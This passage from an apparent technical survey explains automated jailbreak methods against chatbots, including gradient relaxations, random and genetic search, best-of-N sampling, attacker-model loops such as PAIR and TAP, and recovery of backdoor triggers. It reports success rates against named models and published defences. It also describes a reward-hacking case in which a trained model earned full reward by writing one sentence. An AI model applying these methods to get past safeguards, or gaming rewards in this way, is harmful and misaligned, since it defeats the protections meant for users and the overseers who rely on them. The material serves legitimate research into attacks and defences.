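Because of the factor $\pi_k$ in front, a token with a weight of 0.0001 gets only a ten-thousandth of the correction it would otherwise get. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that this traps the search. A token that has lost its weight can hardly recover, even if changes elsewhere in the suffix have made it the right choice.

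Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, took a different route with a method called PEZ. Methods that round after every step stand still when their steps are too short to reach another token. PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous embedding $z$ in the background. It computes the gradient at the nearest real token but applies it to $z$:

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha \nabla L\left(\mathrm{Proj}(z)\right).$$

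Here $\mathrm{Proj}(z)$ is the embedding of the token nearest to $z$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Small steps now add up until $z$ is closer to another token. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can take only a few values.

"Hard Prompts Made Easy" used PEZ to find short descriptions from which an image generator would recreate a picture. On one set of pictures, PEZ's eight-token descriptions scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals, nearly matching the 0.707 of a specialized tool that used about 77 tokens. On chatbots, PEZ did little better than GBDA. It never made a model produce an exact target string, and it got Vicuna to comply with 11% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with none.

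The two-token example suggests one reason. If A and B have embeddings 0 and 1 and both positions start from the same value, the positions always round to the same token and get the same gradient. The search jumps between AA and BB and never tries AB. Unequal starting values can prevent this, but PEZ still computes each gradient at one rounded text and, unlike GCG, doesn't compare that text with alternatives.

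The 2023 comparison also gave GBDA and PEZ much less computation than GCG. Zou and colleagues ran every method for 500 steps, with 16 parallel attempts each for GBDA and PEZ. That is 8,000 gradient computations per method, at most an eighth of the computation GCG used, even if a backward pass takes three times as much as a forward one. But too little computation can't fully explain GBDA's poor results. Geisler and colleagues later tried 128 settings for GBDA and gave it as much time as its rivals, and it still trailed them badly.

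### Relaxations that plan for rounding

Later methods convert mixtures back to real tokens during the search. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, round one position at a time and let gradient descent readjust the others before rounding the next. They start with the position whose mixture is most spread out, because rounding it does the most damage and the other positions can still compensate. In the two-token example, fixing the first position at B moves the second to $q = 0.2$, which rounds to A and gives the good suffix.

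They also measured the rounding gap on BERT classifiers. An attack that rounded every position at once reached the lowest loss before rounding, but its loss then rose sharply, and the classifier still got 43.7% of news articles right. Rounding one position at a time reduced accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 12.9% for GBDA. GBDA did slightly better than the new method on restaurant and business reviews.

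Geisler and colleagues went back to projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images. They adjust the weights directly, then move to the nearest point in the simplex by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. For example, if a gradient step leaves weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the projection subtracts 0.15 and gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. This removes weak tokens, whereas softmax never produces an exact zero. A removed token can also regain weight, because the gradient acts on the weight itself and isn't multiplied by a factor that has shrunk to almost zero, as it can be with softmax.

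Another projection limits how spread out the mixture can be, measured by $1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$. This is zero for a single token, 0.48 for a 60–40 mixture and close to 1 for an even mixture of thousands of tokens. When the mixture exceeds the limit, the projection moves it away from the even mixture and towards a single token. After every step, the attack rounds a copy of the suffix to real tokens, computes its loss and keeps the rounded suffix with the best loss so far.

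On one prompt for the model Falcon-7B-Instruct, these projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases within a minute per request, against 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It ran 28 steps a second, while GCG, which tests hundreds of candidates per step, took about three seconds per step. The time per request assumes the attacker runs 25 requests in parallel. Geisler and colleagues counted any reply without refusal wording as a success.

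Most of the gain over GBDA came from working directly in the simplex. Adding the limit on spread lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the statistical error. Geisler and colleagues conceded that many steps could pass before the rounded suffix improved, so rounding was still the bottleneck.

Other researchers got weaker results from Geisler and colleagues' method. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 200 requests and five models, and under the paper's stricter criterion it succeeded less often than GCG on all five. On Falcon-7B-Instruct, where Geisler and colleagues had found it more efficient than GCG, it succeeded in 19% of cases and GCG in 45.5%. Attack results depend so much on settings and time limits that only a comparison at equal compute can rank the methods.

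Jacob Chacko and colleagues' attack optimizes embeddings directly and adds a penalty for moving away from the average token embedding. Real tokens cluster around that average, so the penalty keeps the solution where rounding it to real tokens weakens the attack less. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded in 31.5% of cases, compared with 10% for GCG in the same tests.

The strongest evidence that a relaxation has to manage its own rounding comes from Hu and colleagues' attack, ADC. It begins with mixtures of the whole vocabulary and narrows them as the search succeeds. At each step, a position may keep only its $S$ heaviest tokens, where

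$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model currently gets wrong}).$$

With eight target tokens wrong, each position may mix almost 3,000 tokens. With three wrong the limit is about 20, and with none wrong it is 1, so each position holds a single real token. When the limit $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC gives some positions one token more than others. The search can therefore mix many tokens while it is far from a solution, and rounding to real tokens at the end changes little.

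Hu and colleagues compared this with limits that stay fixed throughout the search:

| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama-2, allowing mixtures of three tokens instead of two turned a fairly good attack into one that never worked. Presumably the mixtures of three gave solutions to the relaxed problem that no real suffix could match. A fixed limit of one token avoids the rounding gap but gives up most of the freedom that makes relaxation useful. The direction of the gradient at any single step is unreliable in such a restricted search. When Hu and colleagues used only the current gradient, without carrying over earlier ones, attack success on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

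GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests with slightly more computation. But when the goal was to make Llama-2 output exact strings, ADC alone succeeded on 32.6% and GCG on 41.3%, because ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low. Hu and colleagues therefore combined the two, starting with ADC's relaxation and finishing with GCG. The combination produced 75.4% of the strings with two thirds of GCG's maximum computation.

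The combined attack also worked against Zephyr R2D2, an open chatbot trained to refuse requests that carried adversarial suffixes. GCG's success rate against it was zero, while the combined attack succeeded in 26.5% of cases. Effective suffixes therefore existed even though GCG couldn't find them.

### Raising a reward model's score

The same methods apply beyond models that refuse requests, for example to process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning in a solution. Developers use these scores to train other models, so a reward model that scores bad reasoning highly trains them to reason badly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the scores of wrong solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by inserting tokens. They used Gumbel-softmax mixtures, as GBDA does, with a growing penalty on spread-out mixtures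 to push each one towards a single token.

They optimized one sequence of tokens for eight flawed solutions at once. The table gives the average score, where 1 is the maximum.

| Reward model | No tokens added | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion weights | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

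The small Skywork model gave nearly full marks to wrong solutions once the 100 tokens were added. The sequence also worked on eight solutions from the following year's competition, raising their average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The large Skywork model's score barely changed, and the Qwen model's score went down.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size protects the larger Skywork model and that the scoring rule protects Qwen. For Skywork, they used the score of the last step and put the tokens at the end, where the model gives that score. For Qwen, they used the lowest score of any step and put the tokens before the solution. Under Qwen's rule, if three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the overall score is 0.3. Tokens that raise the second step to 0.7 but lower the first to 0.2 reduce the overall score to 0.2, leaving the attacker worse off.

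Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one, that the search failed, also fits the numbers. The optimizer was supposed to raise the score but ended far below its starting point, so its result doesn't show the highest score within reach. Any tokens placed before the solution may lower Qwen's score, or better ones may exist that the relaxation missed. For a single token, Tiwari and colleagues could have settled this by trying the whole vocabulary. On the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens did no better than 50, which also suggests a limit of the search. With only eight solutions per test, averages also vary a lot by chance. Before any tokens were added, Qwen gave the flawed solutions from one year an average of 0.658 and those from the next 0.287.

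Another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues is evidence against interpreting Qwen's result as robustness. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model's scores as the reward. With Qwen as the reward model, the average score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers dropped to zero. The language model had learned to write a single introductory sentence and stop, because a solution without any mathematics contains no wrong step.

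That model's success shows that worthless text can get full marks from Qwen. It doesn't prove that inserting 100 tokens could work, because the model could replace the whole solution, while the inserted tokens had to outweigh errors that stayed in place. The model's search used only the reward model's scores, not its gradients.

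## Random and evolutionary search

An attacker can also search without gradients by changing the text, running the model and keeping the changes that work. Every candidate is real text, so there is no continuous solution to round to tokens, and discreteness is no special obstacle. Without gradients, however, the attacker needs another way to choose which of several hundred thousand possible swaps to test.

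### Propose, score, select

Searches of this kind start with one or more texts, propose random variations, score them and select which to keep. In the simplest form, with $P_t$ for the texts kept at step $t$, $C_t$ for the new candidates and $s$ for the score,

$$P_{t+1} = \text{the } k \text{ texts in } P_t \cup C_t \text{ with the highest } s.$$

The score might be the negative token-forcing loss, which an attacker can compute from output probabilities alone. The main methods differ in which candidates they keep and how they propose new ones.

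| Method | What it keeps | How it makes a new candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Random local search | One text | Changes one or a few tokens at random |
| Genetic algorithm | A population of texts | Combines two texts, then changes the result slightly |
| Beam search | Several unfinished texts | Adds one token to the end |
| Repeated independent sampling | Nothing | Varies the original request afresh each time |

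*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to attack a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. The attacker saw only the probability the classifier gave each label. The search began with 60 altered copies of a review and scored each by the probability of the wrong label. It kept the best copy unchanged and replaced the other 59 with "children" of two parent copies, choosing high-scoring parents more often. Each child took each word at random from one parent or the other, a step called crossover. The search then mutated the child by replacing one word with whichever of up to four near-synonyms raised the score most.

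Crossover can combine changes that the search found separately. If one parent has useful replacements at two positions and the other has them at two others, one child in 16 inherits all four.

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of reviews while changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which made the same replacements without a population, succeeded on 52%. Part of the genetic attack's advantage probably came from testing more texts, since a full run takes about 6,000 queries. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, still use a genetic algorithm guided only by the classifier's output score.

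### Output probabilities and good starting points

Chatbots are harder targets because a small improvement in an attack usually leaves the reply unchanged, though the attacker can detect it from the model's output probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses these probabilities to guide a random local search. Each step replaces a few neighbouring tokens in a suffix added to the prompt, and keeps the change if it makes the reply more likely to start with a chosen token. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps, and the attacker can restart it.

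They also placed each request inside a handwritten prompt and sometimes started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With random search | With random search from an easier request's suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

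The starting point mattered even more on GPT-4o. With the standard handwritten prompt, the success rate was zero, and random search hardly raised it. A prompt written for that model succeeded 72% of the time alone and 100% of the time with search and a suffix from an easier request. Local search can improve a text only if some small change visibly helps, and for a poor starting text there may be no such change.

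AutoDAN, a genetic attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, also depends on its starting point. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) describes it as a hierarchical genetic algorithm, which evolves text at more than one level, such as sentences and words. It starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and also uses GPT-4. In published tests it succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Vicuna but only 2.4% of those to Llama-2, so a good starting point for one model can be nearly useless for another.

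*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduced RAILS, which uses neither gradients nor handwritten prompts. It starts from random tokens, tests a batch of random swaps at each step and keeps the best. With a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations each, basic RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2 and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. This is consistent with GCG's poor ranking of its shortlisted tokens, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless, because *Faster-GCG* made better use of them.

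The full version of RAILS succeeded 80% of the time with the same budget. One addition is a loss that pays no attention to later target tokens until the model gets the earlier ones right:

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model gets any target token before position } k \text{ wrong,} \\ -\log p(t_k \mid \mathbf{x}, t_{<k}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is a large constant, $\mathbf{x}$ is the input and $t_k$ is the $k$-th target token. Without this loss, success was still 77%. Most of the gain came from saving the suffixes tested during the search, trying a varied selection of them and using a classifier to check the replies. This helps because the suffix with the lowest loss isn't always the one that gets a harmful answer. GCG could use the same selection, so the fair comparison is 42% for random swaps against 45% for gradients.

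Dropping gradients also makes it easier to attack several models at once. Gradient methods choose tokens from one model's vocabulary, but without gradients an attacker can score the same string on models with different vocabularies and add up the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues optimized suffixes on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen and then tested them on closed models. The suffixes succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12.2% to GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 in the optimization raised the GPT-4 Turbo rate to 22.0%. All of these targets date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

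### When several tokens must be right at once

Random guessing scales badly when an attack needs several specific tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, a specific pair turns up about once in a billion guesses, and a specific sequence of five about once in $3.4 \times 10^{22}$. At a thousand guesses per second, trying every five-token sequence would take about a trillion years.

Andriushchenko and colleagues faced this problem in a 2024 competition, which they won. The organizers had trained five copies of Llama-2 to stop refusing requests whenever a secret trigger of 5 to 15 tokens appeared, and contestants had to find the triggers. Random search over the whole vocabulary was too inefficient. But the contestants had the weights, and training should have moved the embeddings of the trigger tokens unusually far. By comparing embeddings across the copies, Andriushchenko and colleagues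 cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. That left between 39 million and 916 million possible five-token sequences, few enough for a guided random search.

The trillion-year figure is for the case where a nearly correct sequence scores no better than a completely wrong one. If each correct token instead raised the score regardless of the others, the attacker could try all 32,001 tokens at the first position, keep the best and move on to the next. Searching five positions this way would take 160,005 evaluations, or less than three minutes at the same speed. Real attacks lie between these extremes, because the effect of one token depends on the others.

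An attacker also rarely needs one particular string. With this vocabulary, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. If only one in a billion worked, there would still be about $10^{81}$ working suffixes, and random guessing would find one after about a billion tries. The competition provides some evidence that other strings can replace the planted triggers. On a scale where lower scores mean more harmful replies, the winning triggers totalled −30.22 across the five models, compared with −37.48 for the planted triggers and 12.66 for no trigger.

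When RAILS succeeded, it first did so after an average of 12 steps on Vicuna and 173 on Llama-2. At 1,024 candidates per step, that is about 12,000 and 177,000 evaluations, far fewer than the billion guesses needed to hit one particular pair of tokens. The objection therefore fails for these models, though it would hold if only one exact string could unlock a behaviour and there were no sign of partial progress towards it.

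### Building a suffix from left to right

Beam search builds suffixes token by token, which avoids searching the huge space of complete suffixes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) applies it to chatbots in an attack called BEAST. At each step, BEAST has $k$ unfinished suffixes and samples $k$ possible next tokens for each from the target model's predictions. It then scores all $k^2$ extensions by the target's loss and keeps the best $k$. Keeping several suffixes protects the search from one bad early choice. With $k = 1$, beam search becomes greedy search, as *BeamAttack* (2023) points out for attacks on classifiers.

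With a beam of 15 and a suffix of 40 tokens, BEAST scores about 8,800 candidates. The search took 2.65 minutes on one GPU and succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-7B. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase, and human reviewers largely agreed with the results.

BEAST's suffixes are fairly readable because it samples tokens to which the model assigns high probability. With a one-minute limit, a perplexity filter reduced its success rate on Vicuna only from 89% to 70%. But under the same limit without the filter, it succeeded on just 9% of requests to Llama-2. BEAST never revises a token after adding it, and it seldom tries tokens with low probability. Either restriction could explain its low success rate on Llama-2, since random local search has neither and did much better on that model.

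### When only the reply is visible

All these chatbot searches rely on output probabilities to guide them, so they lose that guidance if the attacker sees only the final text. Suppose a token swap raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in 100,000. An attacker who sees output probabilities can detect this tenfold improvement in one query, but one who sees only replies would need hundreds of thousands of them, because nearly every reply is a refusal either way.

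Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, built a graded score from the text itself. A separate model turns both the chatbot's reply and the desired reply into vectors, $u$ and $v$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A genetic algorithm then evolves one suffix for many requests, testing each candidate on 50 of them. A run of 100 generations, with 10 to 30 suffixes in each, takes 50,000 to 150,000 queries. Lapid and colleagues reported that Llama-2 and Vicuna answered requests with these suffixes that they had previously refused. But similarity is a crude guide, because if every candidate gets the same standard refusal, they all score the same and the algorithm has no basis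 for choosing which to keep.

Attackers who see only a classifier's chosen label have another option. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label. A genetic algorithm improves the result. Because the attacker starts from a text that already fools the classifier, they can score candidates by similarity to the original, without the classifier's probabilities. This works because random synonyms often fool a classifier, but someone attacking a chatbot usually has no successful attack to start from.

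A developer can therefore make the search harder by hiding output probabilities. In 2024, Anthropic didn't provide them for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their random search on Claude directly. They optimized suffixes on GPT-4 instead, and with a handwritten prompt these succeeded on all 50 requests to Claude 3 Sonnet but none to Claude 3 Opus. Like gradient masking, hiding probabilities removes the information that guides the search but leaves the adversarial inputs in place. Anthropic's interface also let users write the beginning of Claude's reply. Doing this with a handwritten prompt succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Opus without any search, which is the kind of easier attack that premise 4 rules out.

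### Many independent tries

An attacker with no graded score can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 500. An attacker needs about $0.69/p$ tries for a 50% chance, or 69 in this example.

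*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a random search attack that uses only the model's replies. Each try makes random surface changes to the request, such as different capitalization, while keeping it readable. A classifier checks each reply for harmful content. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 tries, which cost $9, and 89% within 10,000.

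These results show that requests differ in difficulty. If every request to Claude had the same chance per try, 41% success after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.5%, and practically no request would survive 10,000 tries. In fact 22% did. Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate $A(N)$ roughly follows a power law,

$$-\log A(N) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. A curve through the two Claude results has $b \approx 0.28$ and gives about 88% success after 100,000 tries. Using only the first 1,000 tries on text, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

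Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how a power law can arise although the failure probability for each request falls exponentially. Suppose the density of requests with success probability $p$ is close to $Cp^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small. The average failure rate after many tries is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

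where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. The requests that survive $N$ tries are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and their share shrinks like $N^{-b}$. Llama-3-8B didn't follow a power law in Hughes and colleagues' data, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it had no such group of very resistant requests.

Because requests vary in difficulty, a test with one try per request can also rank attacks wrongly. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random text changes did worse than the other attack on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The researchers fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to each request's probability of success. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after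 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly rises with $N$. A power law fitted to a few tries would then overestimate how many requests stay safe after many tries. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts erred in this direction for the models that were easiest to attack. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results for up to 10,000. Most of these experiments added noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text, though a check with altered characters supported the same structure.

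All these calculations fail if the tries aren't independent. A model at temperature 0 always picks its most probable next token, so sending the same text 100 times is essentially one try repeated, and the success probability stays at $p$. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this error in their own experiment, where a fixed prompt, temperature 0 and a fixed random seed had made 100 tries nearly identical. They recommend counting the distinct replies.

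Repeated attempts help little unless the text or the model's sampling varies. Hughes and colleagues found that resending unaltered requests at temperature 0 hardly helped across 500 tries. At temperature 1, where the model samples tokens at random, changing the text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending it. When the successful texts were sent again at temperature 1, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the successes were therefore partly luck, and discreteness offers no protection against an attacker who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

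Repeated sampling also reduces the computation that other searches need. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one step of optimizing a prompt takes up to 100 times as much computation as sampling one more reply. Sampling 100 to 200 replies to a partly optimized prompt achieved the same level of harm as optimizing longer and sampling once, with up to 100 times less computation.

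## Language models that write the attacks

Random search changes tokens without regard to their meaning, so most of its proposals are useless and the attacker has to test thousands of them. A second language model can make better proposals. The attacker tells it the goal, it writes complete candidate texts, and the attacker sends them to the target. Each step of the search then changes the idea or phrasing instead of individual tokens.

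The questions "When does the library close tonight?" and "How late can I return a book in person this evening?" have much the same answer but share almost no words. A language model can rewrite the first as the second in one step, while a search that swaps one token at a time would need about ten swaps, and most of the texts along the way would be nonsense.

A language model that writes attacks also searches a much smaller space than the set of all token strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ strings of 100 tokens. If the model in effect chooses among ten plausible tokens at each position, it writes one of about $10^{100}$ texts. That is still far too many to try, but nearly all of them make sense, and very many are different wordings of the same idea. An attacker who finds an idea that works can often use any of several wordings.

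Because chatbots respond to meaningful requests, an attacker can strongly affect the output without unusual tokens. But searching with a language model misses nearly all meaningless strings, including most of the suffixes that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) finds, because the model rarely writes them.

### Refining one text or many

The best-known method of this kind is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It uses an attacker model $A$, a target model $T$ and a judge, a program that decides whether a reply contains what the attacker wants. With $C_k$ for the record of everything tried up to step $k$, one step is

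$$P_k \sim q_A(C_{k-1}), \qquad R_k \sim q_T(P_k), \qquad S_k = \mathrm{Judge}(P_k, R_k).$$

The attacker model writes a text $P_k$ after reading the record, the target replies with $R_k$, and the judge gives a score $S_k$. If the attempt failed, the method adds all three to the record and repeats. Unlike a genetic algorithm that receives only scores, the attacker model also reads the target's replies, so it can adjust to the wording of a refusal even when every attempt so far has scored zero.

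Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations of at most three steps each, or up to 90 queries in total. Against the chatbot Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and needed 10 queries per success, compared with GCG's 256,000 evaluations. PAIR took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours. PAIR was thus about 190 times faster, a much smaller improvement than the reduction in queries, partly because each PAIR query requires the target to write a whole reply and two other models to run as well.

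PAIR follows each line of attempts separately. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, made the lines compete. Their method, TAP, has the attacker model write four variations of every text it currently keeps. A judge model removes variations that have drifted away from the original request, and the target answers the rest. The judge then scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the notation of *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), the texts kept for the next round are

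$$S_{t+1} = \mathrm{TopK}_W\left(\mathcal{P}_{\text{valid}}^{(t)};\, r\right),$$

the $W$ variations with the highest scores $r$ among those still on topic. This is beam search again, except that each extension is a rewritten text instead of one more token. Mehrotra and colleagues kept up to ten texts for up to ten rounds and stopped at the first success.

The table gives their success rates on 50 harmful requests, with the average number of queries in brackets. All the targets date from 2023 or 2024.

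| Target | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (15) | 98% (12) | 98% (256,000) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% (60) | 4% (66) | 54% (256,000) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (40) | 90% (29) | needs weights |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40) | 94% (16) | needs weights |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55) | 60% (116) | needs weights |

Most of TAP's advantage comes from branching. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variation per text, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the whole search 40 times to make up for the lost attempts. Removing the check for drifting texts lowered success to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries.

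For targets like GPT-4, these results contradict premise 4, that the attacker has no easier method than a search over tokens. The attacks took only a few dozen queries and needed no gradients or output probabilities. The exception is Llama-2, where GCG found working suffixes for about half the requests and both language-model attacks found almost none, so readable texts don't include every attack that a token search can find.

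That gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. In a later version of their comparison, Chao and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2 and PAIR on 4%. This version used different requests and a stricter judge, which missed 47% of the successes that human annotators recognized. But missing 47% of successes would only lower a rate of 54% to about 29%, so the judge can't explain the whole difference.

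### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model without training it further. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to write better attacks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded behaviour.

Let $\phi$ stand for the attacker model's weights, $\pi_\phi(x)$ for the probability that it writes the text $x$, and $r(x)$ for the score that $x$ gets against the target. Training tries to raise the average score,

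$$J(\phi) = \sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\, r(x).$$

The scores don't depend on $\phi$, so only the probabilities change when the weights do. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_x r(x)\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(x) = \sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\, r(x)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x).$$

The last sum is an average over texts that the attacker model writes, so sampling can estimate it. With $N$ sampled texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the policy-gradient estimate is

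$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r(x_i) - b\right) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\left(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of text $i$. The constant $b$ is usually close to the average score. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected result, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of that sum is zero, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

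The formula takes derivatives with respect to the attacker model's weights, not tokens. Those weights are real numbers, so they can be changed in small steps, and every sample is already text, so nothing has to be rounded. The formula doesn't use the target's weights and depends on the target only through $r(x)$, one number per text, which a classifier, a person or a commercial chatbot can supply.

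Suppose the attacker model can write only two texts, A and B, and one weight $\phi$ sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. Text A scores 1 and B scores 0. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\phi$ is $1 - p$, so if $p$ is 0.2 and $b$ is zero, each sample of A contributes 0.8 and each sample of B contributes nothing. On average, one sample in five is A, so the average contribution is 0.16. This equals the true slope of the average score, $p(1-p)$, and is found without measuring how the score changes between A and B.

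The estimate is useless when no text in the batch succeeds. If one text in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0, only 6% of 64-text batches contain a success, and the other 94% give no information about which texts are better. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage of rewards from well-defended targets as one of two basic difficulties with the approach. The other is that attackers trained against weaker targets tend to learn tricks that don't transfer. A graded score eases the first difficulty in the same way that output probabilities help random search.

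### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes, and human attackers. Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

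| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | above 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | | Gradient | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
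| A separate model as a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

The papers that introduced most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on a fixed collection of known attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran such a collection against the two prompting defences in the first row, they also saw rates as low as 1%. The defences blocked the attacks their designers had anticipated but failed against attacks tuned to them.

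Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. They attribute the unreliability to discreteness, since the space of inputs is vast and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. But their results can't be used to rank the methods, because they tested each defence with whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The gradient attack in the table did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. They also allowed the attacker a lot of computation, so the table is better evidence that adversarial inputs exist despite these defences than that finding them takes little computation.

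People were the most successful attackers. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they tried. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, where one participant's success was enough to count. With 500 people, even a 1% chance each would nearly guarantee a success, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical participant beats the algorithm.

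The ranking of human and automated attackers can reverse when success is measured per attempt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. A crowd of people tries many different ideas, which matters most when one success is enough, while a program can easily repeat a good idea.

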